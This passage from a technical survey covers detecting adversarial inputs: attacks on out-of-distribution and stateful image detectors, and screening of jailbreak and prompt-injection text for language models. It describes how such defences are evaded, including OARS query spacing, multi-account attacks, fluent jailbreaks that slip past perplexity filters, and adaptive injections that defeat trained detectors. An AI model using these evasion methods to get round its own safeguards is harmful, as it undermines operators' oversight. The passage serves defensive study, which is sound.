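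A detector that reads a classifier's features also has to keep working when that classifier is replaced. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) moved detectors between three standard image networks. Reusing a detector without changes gave an AUROC of 0.299, well below chance, because the new network's features mean different things. GraphRectify keeps the main part of the detector and trains small adapters for the new features, using the old network's features for the same image as a guide. This raised the average AUROC to 0.877, against 0.840 for a new detector trained from scratch. With only 1% of the training data, training from scratch worked better. GraphRectify also has to run the old network alongside the new one.

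The GraphRectify detectors were trained on PGD attacks against the classifier alone, then tested on four attacks that also targeted the detector. Their average AUROC ranged from 0.836 on the single-step attack to 0.912 on a 100-step search. Longer searches may have gained more by fooling the classifier than by evading the detector, but the paper does not report how many images did both. All four attacks used the training budget of 8/255, so the results are evidence that detection transfers between search methods, but not that it transfers between kinds of image change.

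### Two ways to attack an out-of-distribution detector

Fort's small changes could make a foreign input look normal, so that the system labels something it should have refused, or make a normal input look foreign, so that the system refuses a legitimate request. A defence against one may give no protection against the other.

Chen and colleagues trained their detector, ALOE, against both. They started from outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure about a collection of outliers, and put an attack inside each half of the loss:

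average over normal images of [ max over x′ of CE(f(x′), y) ] + λ · average over outliers of [ max over x′ of CE(f(x′), u) ],

where u gives every class the same probability. If an attack raises a ten-class network's top probability for an outlier from 15% to 80%, with the rest divided evenly, the loss rises from 2.31 to 3.45. The designer then adjusts the weights to bring it down on the altered outlier.

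Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, found that such defences had looked strong because the tests were weak. Some tests used a perturbation budget of only 1/255, and others attacked the classifier's label instead of the detector's score. One defence, OSAD, had an AUROC of 0.813 when the attack targeted the label and 0.544 when it targeted the score. Azizmalayeri and colleagues retrained several defences for a budget of 8/255 and attacked their scores directly. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, averaged over eight out-of-distribution datasets.

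| Detector | No attack | Normal images altered | Foreign images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.136 | 0.495 | 0.000 |
| ATOM | 0.983 | 0.156 | 0.447 | 0.067 |
| ALOE, confidence | 0.843 | 0.664 | 0.538 | 0.287 |
| ATD | 0.943 | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.693 |

Of the detectors compared, ATOM did best without an attack but worst when the attacker altered both normal and foreign images. It trains only against altered foreign images, which leaves it vulnerable to altered normal ones. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, its AUROC was 0.728 when the attacker altered foreign images and 0.089 when the attacker altered normal ones.

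Azizmalayeri and colleagues' own method, ATD, extracts features with an adversarially trained classifier and trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell normal features from foreign ones. The foreign examples come from photographs of food and from a generator that produces artificial features. During training, ATD attacks the normal images and the food photographs but not the artificial features, since the generator is already trained to make those fool the discriminator.

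Most of the robustness comes from the features. With an ordinarily trained feature extractor, the AUROC was 0.029 when both kinds of image were altered. Robust features raised it to 0.511, even without attacks in the discriminator's training. The full method reached 0.693, but this was measured against one type of search with a single random start, and a more varied attack might lower it.

Protecting both directions at once can be impossible. If a normal image and a foreign one differ by no more than 2ε at every pixel value, an attacker can move both to the point halfway between them, and the detector must misclassify one. With a budget of ε = 8/255, the two images can differ by at most 16/255 at any pixel value. Photographs of different things are rarely that similar, so this limit does not explain the failures in the table. But Azizmalayeri and colleagues show in a two-dimensional example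 that training against attacks on one set can reduce the margin around the other.

A more recent method tries to protect both directions without retraining the classifier. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, make 25 noisy copies of an image and compute an existing score for each. In their convention, higher scores are more normal. If m is the median of the 25 scores and T is the value that 95% of normal images exceed, their method, ROSS, outputs

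m if m ≤ T, and T + (m − T) · (1 + 0.05/d) if m > T,

where d is the median distance of the scores from m. Suppose T is 0.5 and m is 0.8. The output is 2.3 if the scores are stable, with d = 0.01, but only 0.95 if d = 0.1. The bonus applies only above T because some very unusual images get stable scores that are consistently low.

The figures below are AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and a budget of 8/255. The boundary-distance score estimates how far an image is from the classifier's decision boundaries. PRO is an earlier method that looks for small changes to an image that lower its score.

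| Score | Normal images made to look foreign | Foreign images made to look normal |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.279 | 0.038 |
| Boundary distance | 0.355 | 0.179 |
| Boundary distance with PRO | 0.541 | 0.196 |
| Boundary distance with ROSS | 0.591 | 0.588 |

PRO helps mainly in one direction, while ROSS helps about equally in both. But 0.59 is not far above chance, and at a 5% false alarm rate this version of ROSS missed more than 80% of the foreign images. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, no version exceeded 0.45. The attacks in these comparisons follow the gradient of the underlying score, not that of ROSS. An attacker could average the gradient over noisy copies, as others did against Roth's noise test. Stoica and colleagues present ROSS as a lightweight first line of defence and accept that adversarially trained detectors may do better against stronger attacks.

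### Proving a limit on confidence

Training a detector against attacks doesn't guarantee that it will withstand a better one. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) calculate an upper limit on the classifier's confidence that holds for every image within an L-infinity distance ε of an out-of-distribution image. If the limit is low, no attack within that distance can make the classifier confident.

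They use interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in the network with a lowest and a highest possible value. Suppose two pixel values are 0.5 and 0.4 and ε is 0.01, so the first can be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.51 and the second from 0.39 to 0.41. A unit in the first layer computes 2 times the first, minus 3 times the second, plus 0.5. Its highest possible value uses the top of the first range and the bottom of the second: 2 × 0.51 − 3 × 0.39 + 0.5 = 0.35. Its lowest is 0.25. These limits become the input ranges for the next layer, and so on.

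At the last layer, the calculation gives an upper limit on how far each logit can exceed every other. If there are ten logits and none can exceed another by more than 1 anywhere in the ball, the confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹), or about 23%. The limits are valid but often higher than necessary, because the calculation lets every unit reach its extreme at once, which may be impossible for any single image.

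Their training method, GOOD, lowers these limits on a large collection of outliers while the network learns to classify normal images. They test it with a guaranteed AUROC, which compares the confidence on unaltered normal images with the upper limit for each foreign image. No attack within the ball can lower the AUROC below this value. The accuracy column compares GOOD with ordinary training of a similar network.

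| Normal images | Radius of ball | Accuracy, ordinary and GOOD | Foreign images | AUROC, no attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.4%, 98.7% | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.780 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.4%, 98.7% | Handwritten letters | 0.990 | 0.033 |
| SVHN | 0.03 | 95.5%, 96.3% | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 90.1%, 90.1% | CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.423 |

The guarantee is excellent for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs, which look nothing like them, and nearly worthless for telling digits from letters. On CIFAR-10 it is below chance, though well above the 0.130 that the ordinary network scored under an actual attack. The CIFAR-10 version applies the limit to only the easiest 80% of training outliers, because the outlier collection still contained pictures of CIFAR-10's own classes. Applying it to all of them raised the guaranteed AUROC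 to 0.542 but lowered the AUROC without an attack to 0.700.

GOOD needs a fairly shallow network because its intervals widen with every layer. Its accuracy is several percentage points lower than a better network's, although the earlier accuracy figures appear to show no loss. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, report 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 87.4% for a version of GOOD that they retrained with different outliers.

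Their own method, ProoD, avoids most of this cost by certifying a separate, small network. This discriminator estimates the probability q(x) that an image is normal, and the system outputs

p(y|x) = q(x) · p_f(y|x) + (1 − q(x)) / K,

where p_f is the output of an ordinary classifier with K classes. If interval bounds show that q is at most 0.3 throughout a ball, then with ten classes the confidence is at most 0.3 + 0.7/10 = 0.37, however badly an attack corrupts the classifier. The classifier can be as deep as the designer likes because the proof does not depend on it.

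On CIFAR-10, ProoD was 94.99% accurate. With SVHN images as the outliers, its AUROC was 0.983 without an attack and at least 0.533 under any attack with a radius of 0.01. The strongest attack tried reduced the AUROC to 0.541, so the guarantee is nearly exact. With nine groups of animals from ImageNet as the normal data, the guaranteed AUROC was 0.674 for photographs of aircraft and 0.575 for flowers. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the guaranteed AUROC for SVHN was only 0.197.

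Meinke and colleagues also show why a proof can be worth having even when it guarantees little. ACET, which trains against attacks on foreign images but has no proof, had kept an AUROC of 0.745 on attacked CIFAR-100 images in Bitterwolf and colleagues' tests. Meinke and colleagues retrained it on a different network with different outliers, and a more varied attack reduced the AUROC to 0.040. Such defences are hard to test partly because they make the network's output almost constant around foreign images. The gradient there can be exactly zero, so a simple search has no direction to follow. The new attack started from several points, including a lower-contrast copy of the image, and added a search that needs no gradient.

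Both certified methods protect only against out-of-distribution images made to look normal. Meinke and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that some altered normal images are so atypical that a detector should arguably reject them, and that robustness on normal images usually reduces accuracy. The choice is reasonable if the aim is to prevent confident mistakes, but it leaves the system open to attackers who want legitimate inputs rejected.

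The guarantees are also weaker than the AUROCs suggest. An operator has to choose a threshold, and Meinke and colleagues found that neither ProoD nor any other method they tested could give a useful limit on the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate. So even with a guaranteed AUROC of 0.533, an attacker might get nearly every foreign image past the detector at that threshold.

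## Scoring a user's sequence of queries

Apart from Grosse's batch test, all the scores so far use only one input at a time. An attacker who lacks the model's parameters has to find an adversarial image by trial and error, sending the model many slightly different versions of one picture. Each version may look harmless, but normal users rarely send hundreds of near-copies. A stateful detector records past queries and treats a new one as suspicious if it closely resembles them.

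### Finding a gradient from labels alone

A black-box attacker has to estimate the gradient from the model's answers. HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the model's labels, starts from an image that the model already gives the wrong label and moves it towards the original photograph. Each round has three steps:

1. The attack tries points on the line between the current image and the original until it finds where the label changes.
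2. It sends n copies of the image at that boundary, each with a small random change uᵢ. It records φᵢ = 1 if the copy gets the wrong label and −1 if it gets the right one.
3. It moves the image in the direction (1/n) · Σᵢ (φᵢ − φ̄) · uᵢ, where φ̄ is the average of the φᵢ.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the changes are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). If the first two copies get the wrong label and the others get the right one, the estimated direction is (0.5, 0.5), so the attacker should brighten both pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a useful estimate takes many more copies. The copies must also be close together, because the estimate applies only to a small part of the boundary.

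*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) measured how many queries this takes. HopSkipJump averaged 1,205 queries per image against an undefended CIFAR-10 network and 12,402 against an ImageNet network. Across eight attacks on ImageNet, consecutive queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of normal images.

### Comparing queries within one account

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the idea with a detector that analyses each account's queries separately. A small network turns each query into a short list of numbers, with similar lists for images that look similar. The detector then averages the distance from a new query to its 50 nearest neighbours among the account's earlier queries. An average below a set threshold is suspicious, and the service bans the account. They chose the threshold so that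 the detector would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images if one user sent them all in random order.

The defence relies on accounts being hard to open, for example because each one requires a phone number or a credit card. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) found in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that attackers needed only 2 to 21 accounts, depending on the attack, to succeed at least 98% of the time. In one attack that Li, Shan and colleagues traced, the attacker opened a new account after every ban and got answers to 322 of 328 queries.

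### How Blacklight fingerprints a query

Blacklight, the detector that Li, Shan and colleagues built, ignores accounts and compares each query with everyone's recent queries. For a CIFAR-10 image it works as follows:

1. It adds a secret random number, called a salt, to each pixel value, wraps totals above 255 back round to 0, divides by 50 and rounds down. With a salt of 40, pixel values of 120 and 124 both become 3.
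2. It lays the rounded values out in a row and takes every run of 20 consecutive values, which gives 3,053 overlapping runs.
3. It applies a one-way hash function to each run. Identical runs give identical hashes, but changing any value in a run gives a completely different hash.
4. It keeps the 50 highest hashes as the image's fingerprint and stores them.
5. It counts how many hashes the fingerprint shares with each stored fingerprint. The largest count is the suspiciousness score, and Blacklight rejects the query if the score is above 25.

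Blacklight recognises very close copies of an image, but it can fail to match two queries that differ by less than the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. If every pixel value shifts by 1, each has a 1 in 50 chance of crossing a rounding boundary, so about 67% of the runs of 20 values stay the same (0.98²⁰). If every value shifts by 5, only about 12% do.

Li, Shan and colleagues ran eight attacks on four image collections, and Blacklight detected every attempt. Seven of the attacks triggered it after an average of 2 to 8 queries, while the slower Boundary attack took 18 to 42. When the service rejected all flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

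The false alarm rate was below 0.1% on the standard test images, 0.37% on a million ImageNet photographs and 1.74% on frames from YouTube videos. A service that receives a million photographs a day would wrongly reject about 3,700 at the ImageNet rate. Those rejections are more tolerable than 3,700 alerts for a human reviewer, since a user loses only one answer per false alarm, but users who regularly submit video would get more rejections.

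The fingerprints need little storage, about 2 gigabytes per million queries, but the operator still has to clear them periodically. An attacker could pause after each rejection and resume after the next clearing. Li, Shan and colleagues estimate that the fastest attack would take about three years if the operator cleared the fingerprints daily.

They also tested an attacker who knows the rounding step and the run length and alters each query enough to change its hashes. These queries got past Blacklight, but the changes were so large that the answers no longer helped the search, and no attack succeeded. They concluded that evading detection conflicts with making progress in the attack. Yu and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion about their two-condition detector, but a better search disproved it.

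### OARS learns from rejections

The same thing happened to Blacklight a year later. Feng and colleagues observed that every rejection gives the attacker information about the detector. Their method, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), modifies existing attacks to use that information. It uses the pattern of rejections to estimate how different its queries have to be, spaces them accordingly, and replaces any that the service still rejects. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector the service uses. OARS looks for changes just large enough to avoid rejection, whereas Li, Shan and colleagues' informed attacker changed pixels by a full rounding step.

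The table shows results against Blacklight. Without OARS, all six attacks had a success rate of 0%. NES and Square use the model's probabilities, and the others use only its labels.

| Attack with OARS | Success, CIFAR-10 | Average queries | Success, ImageNet | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 1,540 | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square | 93% | 218 | 84% | 173 |
| HopSkipJump | 82% | 1,615 | 50% | 27,620 |
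| QEBA | 98% | 1,294 | 50% | 37,924 |
| SurFree | 81% | 145 | 93% | 1,006 |
| Boundary | 98% | 3,302 | 38% | 4,262 |

The altered images had to stay within the perturbation budget that Li, Shan and colleagues used. Feng and colleagues also broke three other stateful detectors, each with at least one attack that succeeded 99% of the time or more. At typical prices of $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, Blacklight added less than a dollar to the cost of the cheaper attacks and about $18 to the most expensive.

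Simple repairs did not help much. Setting Blacklight to flag queries that were less alike raised its false alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. A service could hide its rejections by returning random labels, but an attacker could then get a wrong label for an unaltered image by sending it twice. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rates that such similarity scores can reach at a given false alarm rate. Newer attacks may not need OARS. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports an attack whose random variation keeps its queries' fingerprints from matching, while Blacklight detected nearly all the competing attacks every time.

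### Scoring groups of queries

OARS keeps each pair of queries just far enough apart, but hundreds of its queries are still more alike than normal ones. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this similarity by linking each new query to the most similar earlier one. An attack's queries gradually form a large, tree-like group, while most normal queries stay unconnected. The detector scores the similarity within each group, and a neural network then analyzes the shape of the suspicious groups.

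In their tests, OARS attacks succeeded 78% of the time on average against Blacklight and 4% against the group score, which had a false alarm rate of 0.04%. In one ImageNet attack, every query would have passed a test of individual similarity, but the group score stopped the attack.

The detector examines only groups of more than 15 queries, so attacks that need very few queries can finish before it acts. On CIFAR-10, Square with OARS succeeded 20% of the time because it sometimes needed fewer than ten queries. OARS was designed to get past detectors that compare individual queries, so these results don't show how well the group score would detect an attack designed to disguise the group.

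### Adding the history of the model's answers

Similar queries can also be innocent. A fixed camera repeatedly sends nearly the same picture, and Blacklight treats its frames as an attack. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) try to distinguish attacks from innocent queries using the probabilities the model returns. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the probabilities should drift as the search proceeds. They expect the probabilities for camera frames to vary without a pattern.

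Their system first collects similar queries, using fingerprints like Blacklight's but with coarser rounding, more randomness and less overlap between runs. The coarser rounding matches queries that are further apart, which produces more false alarms for the next stage to remove. Once a group has at least 15 queries, the system lists the probability that the model gave, on each query, to the label it chose for the first one. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, which computes

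Q = n(n + 2) · Σₖ rₖ² / (n − k),

where n is the number of queries and rₖ is the correlation between probabilities k queries apart. Suppose the test uses only neighbouring queries (k = 1) and n is 15. A correlation of 0.7 gives Q = 8.9, which would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. A correlation of 0.2 gives Q = 0.7, which would occur about 39% of the time. The system flags groups for which this chance is below 2.5%.

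Lee and colleagues compared it with Blacklight on sequences of 50 queries. The table shows how many of 100 sequences each detector flagged, first for CIFAR-10 and then for ImageNet. They tuned the second version of Blacklight for overall accuracy.

| Sequence | Blacklight | Blacklight, tuned | Lee and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks (five kinds) | 100, 100 | 53, 41 | 100, 100 |
| Unrelated images | 0, 18 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
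| Noisy copies of one image | 97, 76 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Successive camera frames | 100, 96 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The model's answers clearly helped separate these attacks from harmless repetition. But footage of a sunset or a slowly passing car might also make the model's probabilities drift, and the test used frames from very few cameras.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues hid attack queries among thousands of normal ones. On ImageNet, their system detected nearly all the attack queries, and 6% of the queries it flagged were harmless, compared with 42% for Blacklight. They call this share the "false positive rate". It measures how reliable the flags are, but not how often the system would refuse normal users.

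### Whether noise defeats the attacker

Lee and colleagues argue that an attacker can now evade detection only by adding a lot of noise, which "defeats the purpose of an adversarial attack". But a visibly noisy image would work just as well for attackers with no human observer to fool, such as the phone thief.

The argument also conflates noise in the queries with noise in the final image. OARS adds noise to its queries to keep them apart, but the attacker needs only the final image to be clean, and no person needs to see the others. The noise also wasn't very large. For the Boundary attack on CIFAR-10, the noise OARS ended up using had a standard deviation of 8.1, apparently on a scale of 0 to 255. Its L2 length would be about 1.76, almost the same as that of a change of 8/255 to every value. Lee and colleagues say that reliable evasion would take more noise than this, but they don't report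 how much.

Noise could still protect the model, whether or not anyone can detect it, by making the answers useless to the search. In Lee and colleagues' tests, OARS versions of HopSkipJump and Boundary never succeeded against the fingerprint stage within 50,000 queries. However, each test used only 20 images, and 0 successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

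Their version of OARS also seems to have been weak. It never beat Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had succeeded 82% of the time with HopSkipJump and 98% with Boundary, using far fewer than 50,000 queries on average. Lee and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack on the full system. The Ljung–Box test depends on the order of the queries, which an attacker can partly control.

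### Attackers who leave no sequence

In a transfer attack, the attacker develops the adversarial image on a substitute model and sends the real service only the finished image. Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that their approach cannot detect this "by definition", and Blacklight has the same limitation. Both groups suggest adding adversarial training against transferred images. In Li, Shan and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, this reduced the success rate of one transfer attack to 0%. Blacklight did detect attacks that started on a substitute and then refined the image by querying the real model.

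White-box attackers can do the whole search on their own computers. Some black-box attacks also need too few queries to be caught. Against PIHA, a detector similar to Blacklight, the ordinary Square attack succeeded on 29% of CIFAR-10 images with an average of three queries. Out-of-distribution inputs from ordinary users usually resemble nothing in the record, so they score as normal.

*The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) notes that detectors that watch each account also assume the operator can link queries to identifiable people who collaborate little or not at all. With a shared record, the operator doesn't need to link accounts but must keep information about everyone's queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner warn that storing user queries for longer than necessary creates privacy risks. One-way hashes reduce that risk, though Lee and colleagues' system also has to store the model's answers.

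Operators of language models face similar problems. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines attackers who divide a task among identities the service cannot link. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) also considers attackers who try to make the defence block innocent users, so that it becomes impractical to keep running.

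## Detecting malicious prompts sent to language models

A record of past queries doesn't help when one message is enough to do harm, so operators of language models also score the text itself. The text can be malicious in two ways. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material that the model reads for an innocent user. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarise unread emails, one of which is from an attacker and contains instructions to forward the user's private messages.

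Perturbation budgets work poorly for text. An attacker can brighten a pixel by 1/255, but the smallest edit to a sentence changes a whole character, and small edits can have large effects. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), changing "This film is good" to "This film is bad" reverses the meaning, while the typo "goodd" preserves it. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, add that people don't check a language model's inputs, so attackers gain little by making their changes invisible. They suggest limiting the attacker's computing budget instead.

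### Perplexity filters

Perplexity filters apply the density score to text. A language model reads the prompt one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives each token a probability based on the ones before it. The perplexity of a prompt with t tokens is

PPL = exp( −(1/t) · Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ).

If every token has a probability of 1/5, the perplexity is 5. The filter rejects prompts whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

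These filters were a response to attacks such as greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. GCG automatically searches for a string of about 20 tokens that stops the model from refusing a harmful request. The strings usually look like gibberish. In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (2023), Alon and Kamfonas generated 1,407 prompts with GCG and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, an older language model. Nearly 90% scored above 1,000. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, especially very short ones and those containing code, mathematics or languages other than English.

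GCG prompts are fairly long, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on perplexity and length together. It caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks in the test set, and their published scores imply about one false alarm among some 26,000 ordinary prompts. However, it missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks.

Averaging over a whole prompt can hide a short burst of gibberish. Suppose a prompt has 180 tokens with a probability of 1/5 each, and an attacker adds 20 tokens with a probability of 1/5,000 each. The average of −log p rises from 1.61 to 2.30, so the perplexity increases only from 5 to about 10, although any ten consecutive tokens within the added string have a perplexity of 5,000. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a filter that splits the prompt into windows of ten tokens and flags it if any window scores too high. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures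 and Contextual Information* evaluates each token individually, in the context of its neighbours.

Both of Jain and colleagues' filters caught practically every ordinary GCG attack. They then let the attacker minimise

(1 − α) · L_target + α · L_ppl,

where L_target falls as the model becomes more likely to comply and L_ppl falls with perplexity. With α = 0.1, nearly all the attacks passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. With a larger α, the attack worked no better than the plain harmful request. In a further test, shortening the string from 20 tokens to ten raised the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%.

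Image detectors have rarely held up this well against an informed attacker. The difference may be that an attacker cannot adjust words by tiny amounts along a gradient, which makes it harder to search for a successful prompt. Jain and colleagues estimate that GCG needs 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier, and they warn that better text optimisers might change the result.

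The filters also flagged many harmless instructions, 6.3% with the whole-prompt version and 8.9% with the windowed one. Jain and colleagues had set the thresholds using a collection of harmful requests in plain English, so the filters flagged any prompt worded more strangely than those requests. They consider these rates too high to reject flagged prompts outright and suggest passing them to other defences.

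A fluent attack avoids a perplexity filter because perplexity measures how predictable a text's wording is, whatever its purpose. GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" 237 and "This film is goodd" 1,045, so the harmless typing error looks the most suspicious. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested perplexity on fluent malicious documents planted where a language model would retrieve them to answer questions. The AUROC was 0.548 and 0.760 on two collections of general questions and 0.197 on a financial one. In the financial collection, perplexity averaged 11.4 for the malicious documents and 20.1 for the genuine ones, so a filter would have rejected the genuine documents first. According to *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), many jailbreaking methods now routinely keep their text fluent.

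### Detectors trained on known attacks

To detect malicious prompts, developers usually fine-tune a small language model to separate known attacks from harmless prompts, or write patterns by hand that match common attack phrases. A trained detector can respond to what a text asks for as well as to its wording.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested the hand-written patterns of an open-source detector called prompt-shield on three public collections totaling 8,276 attacks. The patterns caught 64%, 55% and 85% of the attacks in the three collections. They caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35 to 45% of subtler injections. A newer component compares text with known attacks while allowing for substituted words, as in DNA sequence alignment. It caught 19 of 20 attacks at first, but none of the 20 once the attacker accounted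 for its substitution table.

That test was tiny, but a much larger one had already given similar results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences, including four trained detectors: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. They tested the detectors on AgentDojo, which simulates an assistant using tools such as email and a calendar. An attack succeeds if the assistant carries out a planted instruction.

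The search uses one language model to write candidate injections and another to rate, from 1 to 10, how close each came to success. The search then builds on the best candidates. The attacker also sees the detector's verdict and confidence score, and can make up to 800 queries per scenario. Because a language model writes the candidates, the search avoids the token-by-token optimisation that made GCG so compute-intensive.

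The table shows results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant. The fixed attack is a standard template that isn't tailored to the detector. The last column gives the share of the user's own tasks that the assistant completed. MELON, in the last row, works differently from the trained detectors.

| Detector | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median queries to first success | User's tasks completed |
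|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

PIGuard resisted the attack best, but the assistant completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if its threshold were loose enough for practical use. Some of the resistance also comes from the assistant itself. With GPT-5 Mini and no detector, the attack succeeded 75% of the time. Adding PromptGuard made no difference, while PIGuard cut the rate to 49%.

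Nasr and colleagues give two reasons for the failures. First, the detectors are neural networks, and an attacker can fool a network and its detector together, as Carlini and Wagner did with images. Second, many successful injections look harmless out of context, so a detector could catch them only by flagging much more legitimate text. For example, an instruction to send an email is normal if the user wrote it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini* similarly points out that the assistant itself may follow a planted instruction because the instruction violates no content policy.

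Human testers did better than the automated search. Over 500 people entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and at least one of them succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios where both methods were tried. The search succeeded in 69% of these scenarios and the best individual in 75%. Most submissions failed, however. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions worked without a defence and 0.4% with MELON. A detector like MELON can still be useful if attackers lose something, such as an account, each time they fail.

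### Tests that rely on a secret

Nasr and colleagues also attacked two detectors that check how a language model behaves when it reads the suspicious text. Data Sentinel asks a separate model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the answer omits the key, the text has presumably diverted the model, so the detector flags it. The designers trained this model against an adaptive attacker, much as Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their image verifier, and reported almost no misses.

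Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model on feedback from the defended system. This model got past Data Sentinel in every case, and the target model then performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defence. The researchers attribute this to the secret-key test being poor at detecting injections that change what a task means without openly overriding the instructions.

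MELON runs the assistant twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If both runs make the same tool call, such as sending an email, the material probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. This assumes that an injection has the same effect in both runs. With Llama 3.3 70B as the assistant, a search that used no knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, because some injections happened to work only in the run with the user's request. An attacker who knew the design and aimed for that result succeeded 95% of the time. Human testers found 69 successful injections.

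### Constitutional Classifiers

The strongest evidence for prompt screening comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop universal jailbreaks, which they define as methods that reliably extract detailed harmful information on the vast majority of questions in a field. They focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They argue that non-experts trying to build these weapons would need reliable help with many steps and could not tell which answers were wrong.

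The designers write a "constitution" that lists, in ordinary language, kinds of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model generates examples of both, which the designers translate, paraphrase and disguise with known jailbreaks. They then fine-tune one classifier on these examples to screen prompts and another to screen answers. The second classifier updates its score with every token and can stop an answer partway through.

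Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype defense and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten test questions. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. None of the reported jailbreaks got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical for a general assistant.

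A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and 23.7% to computing costs. It blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. These figures cover only chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader constitution, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. The bounty hunters had attacked only the prototype, so the evidence that the later version could resist attacks was much weaker.

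### Staged screening

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that testers eventually broke their implementation of the two-classifier design. After an average of 27 hours' work, testers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight questions in a new test, at half the detail of an unprotected model. Some attacks exploited the fact that the second classifier saw the answer without the question. The researchers replaced both classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange, which was harder to fool but needed 50% more compute.

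To reduce the cost, they added a first stage that screens everything cheaply. In the final system, this is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model has already computed while writing its answer:

z_t = Wᵀψ_t + b,

where ψ_t collects the model's internal activations at token t, and training sets W and b. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

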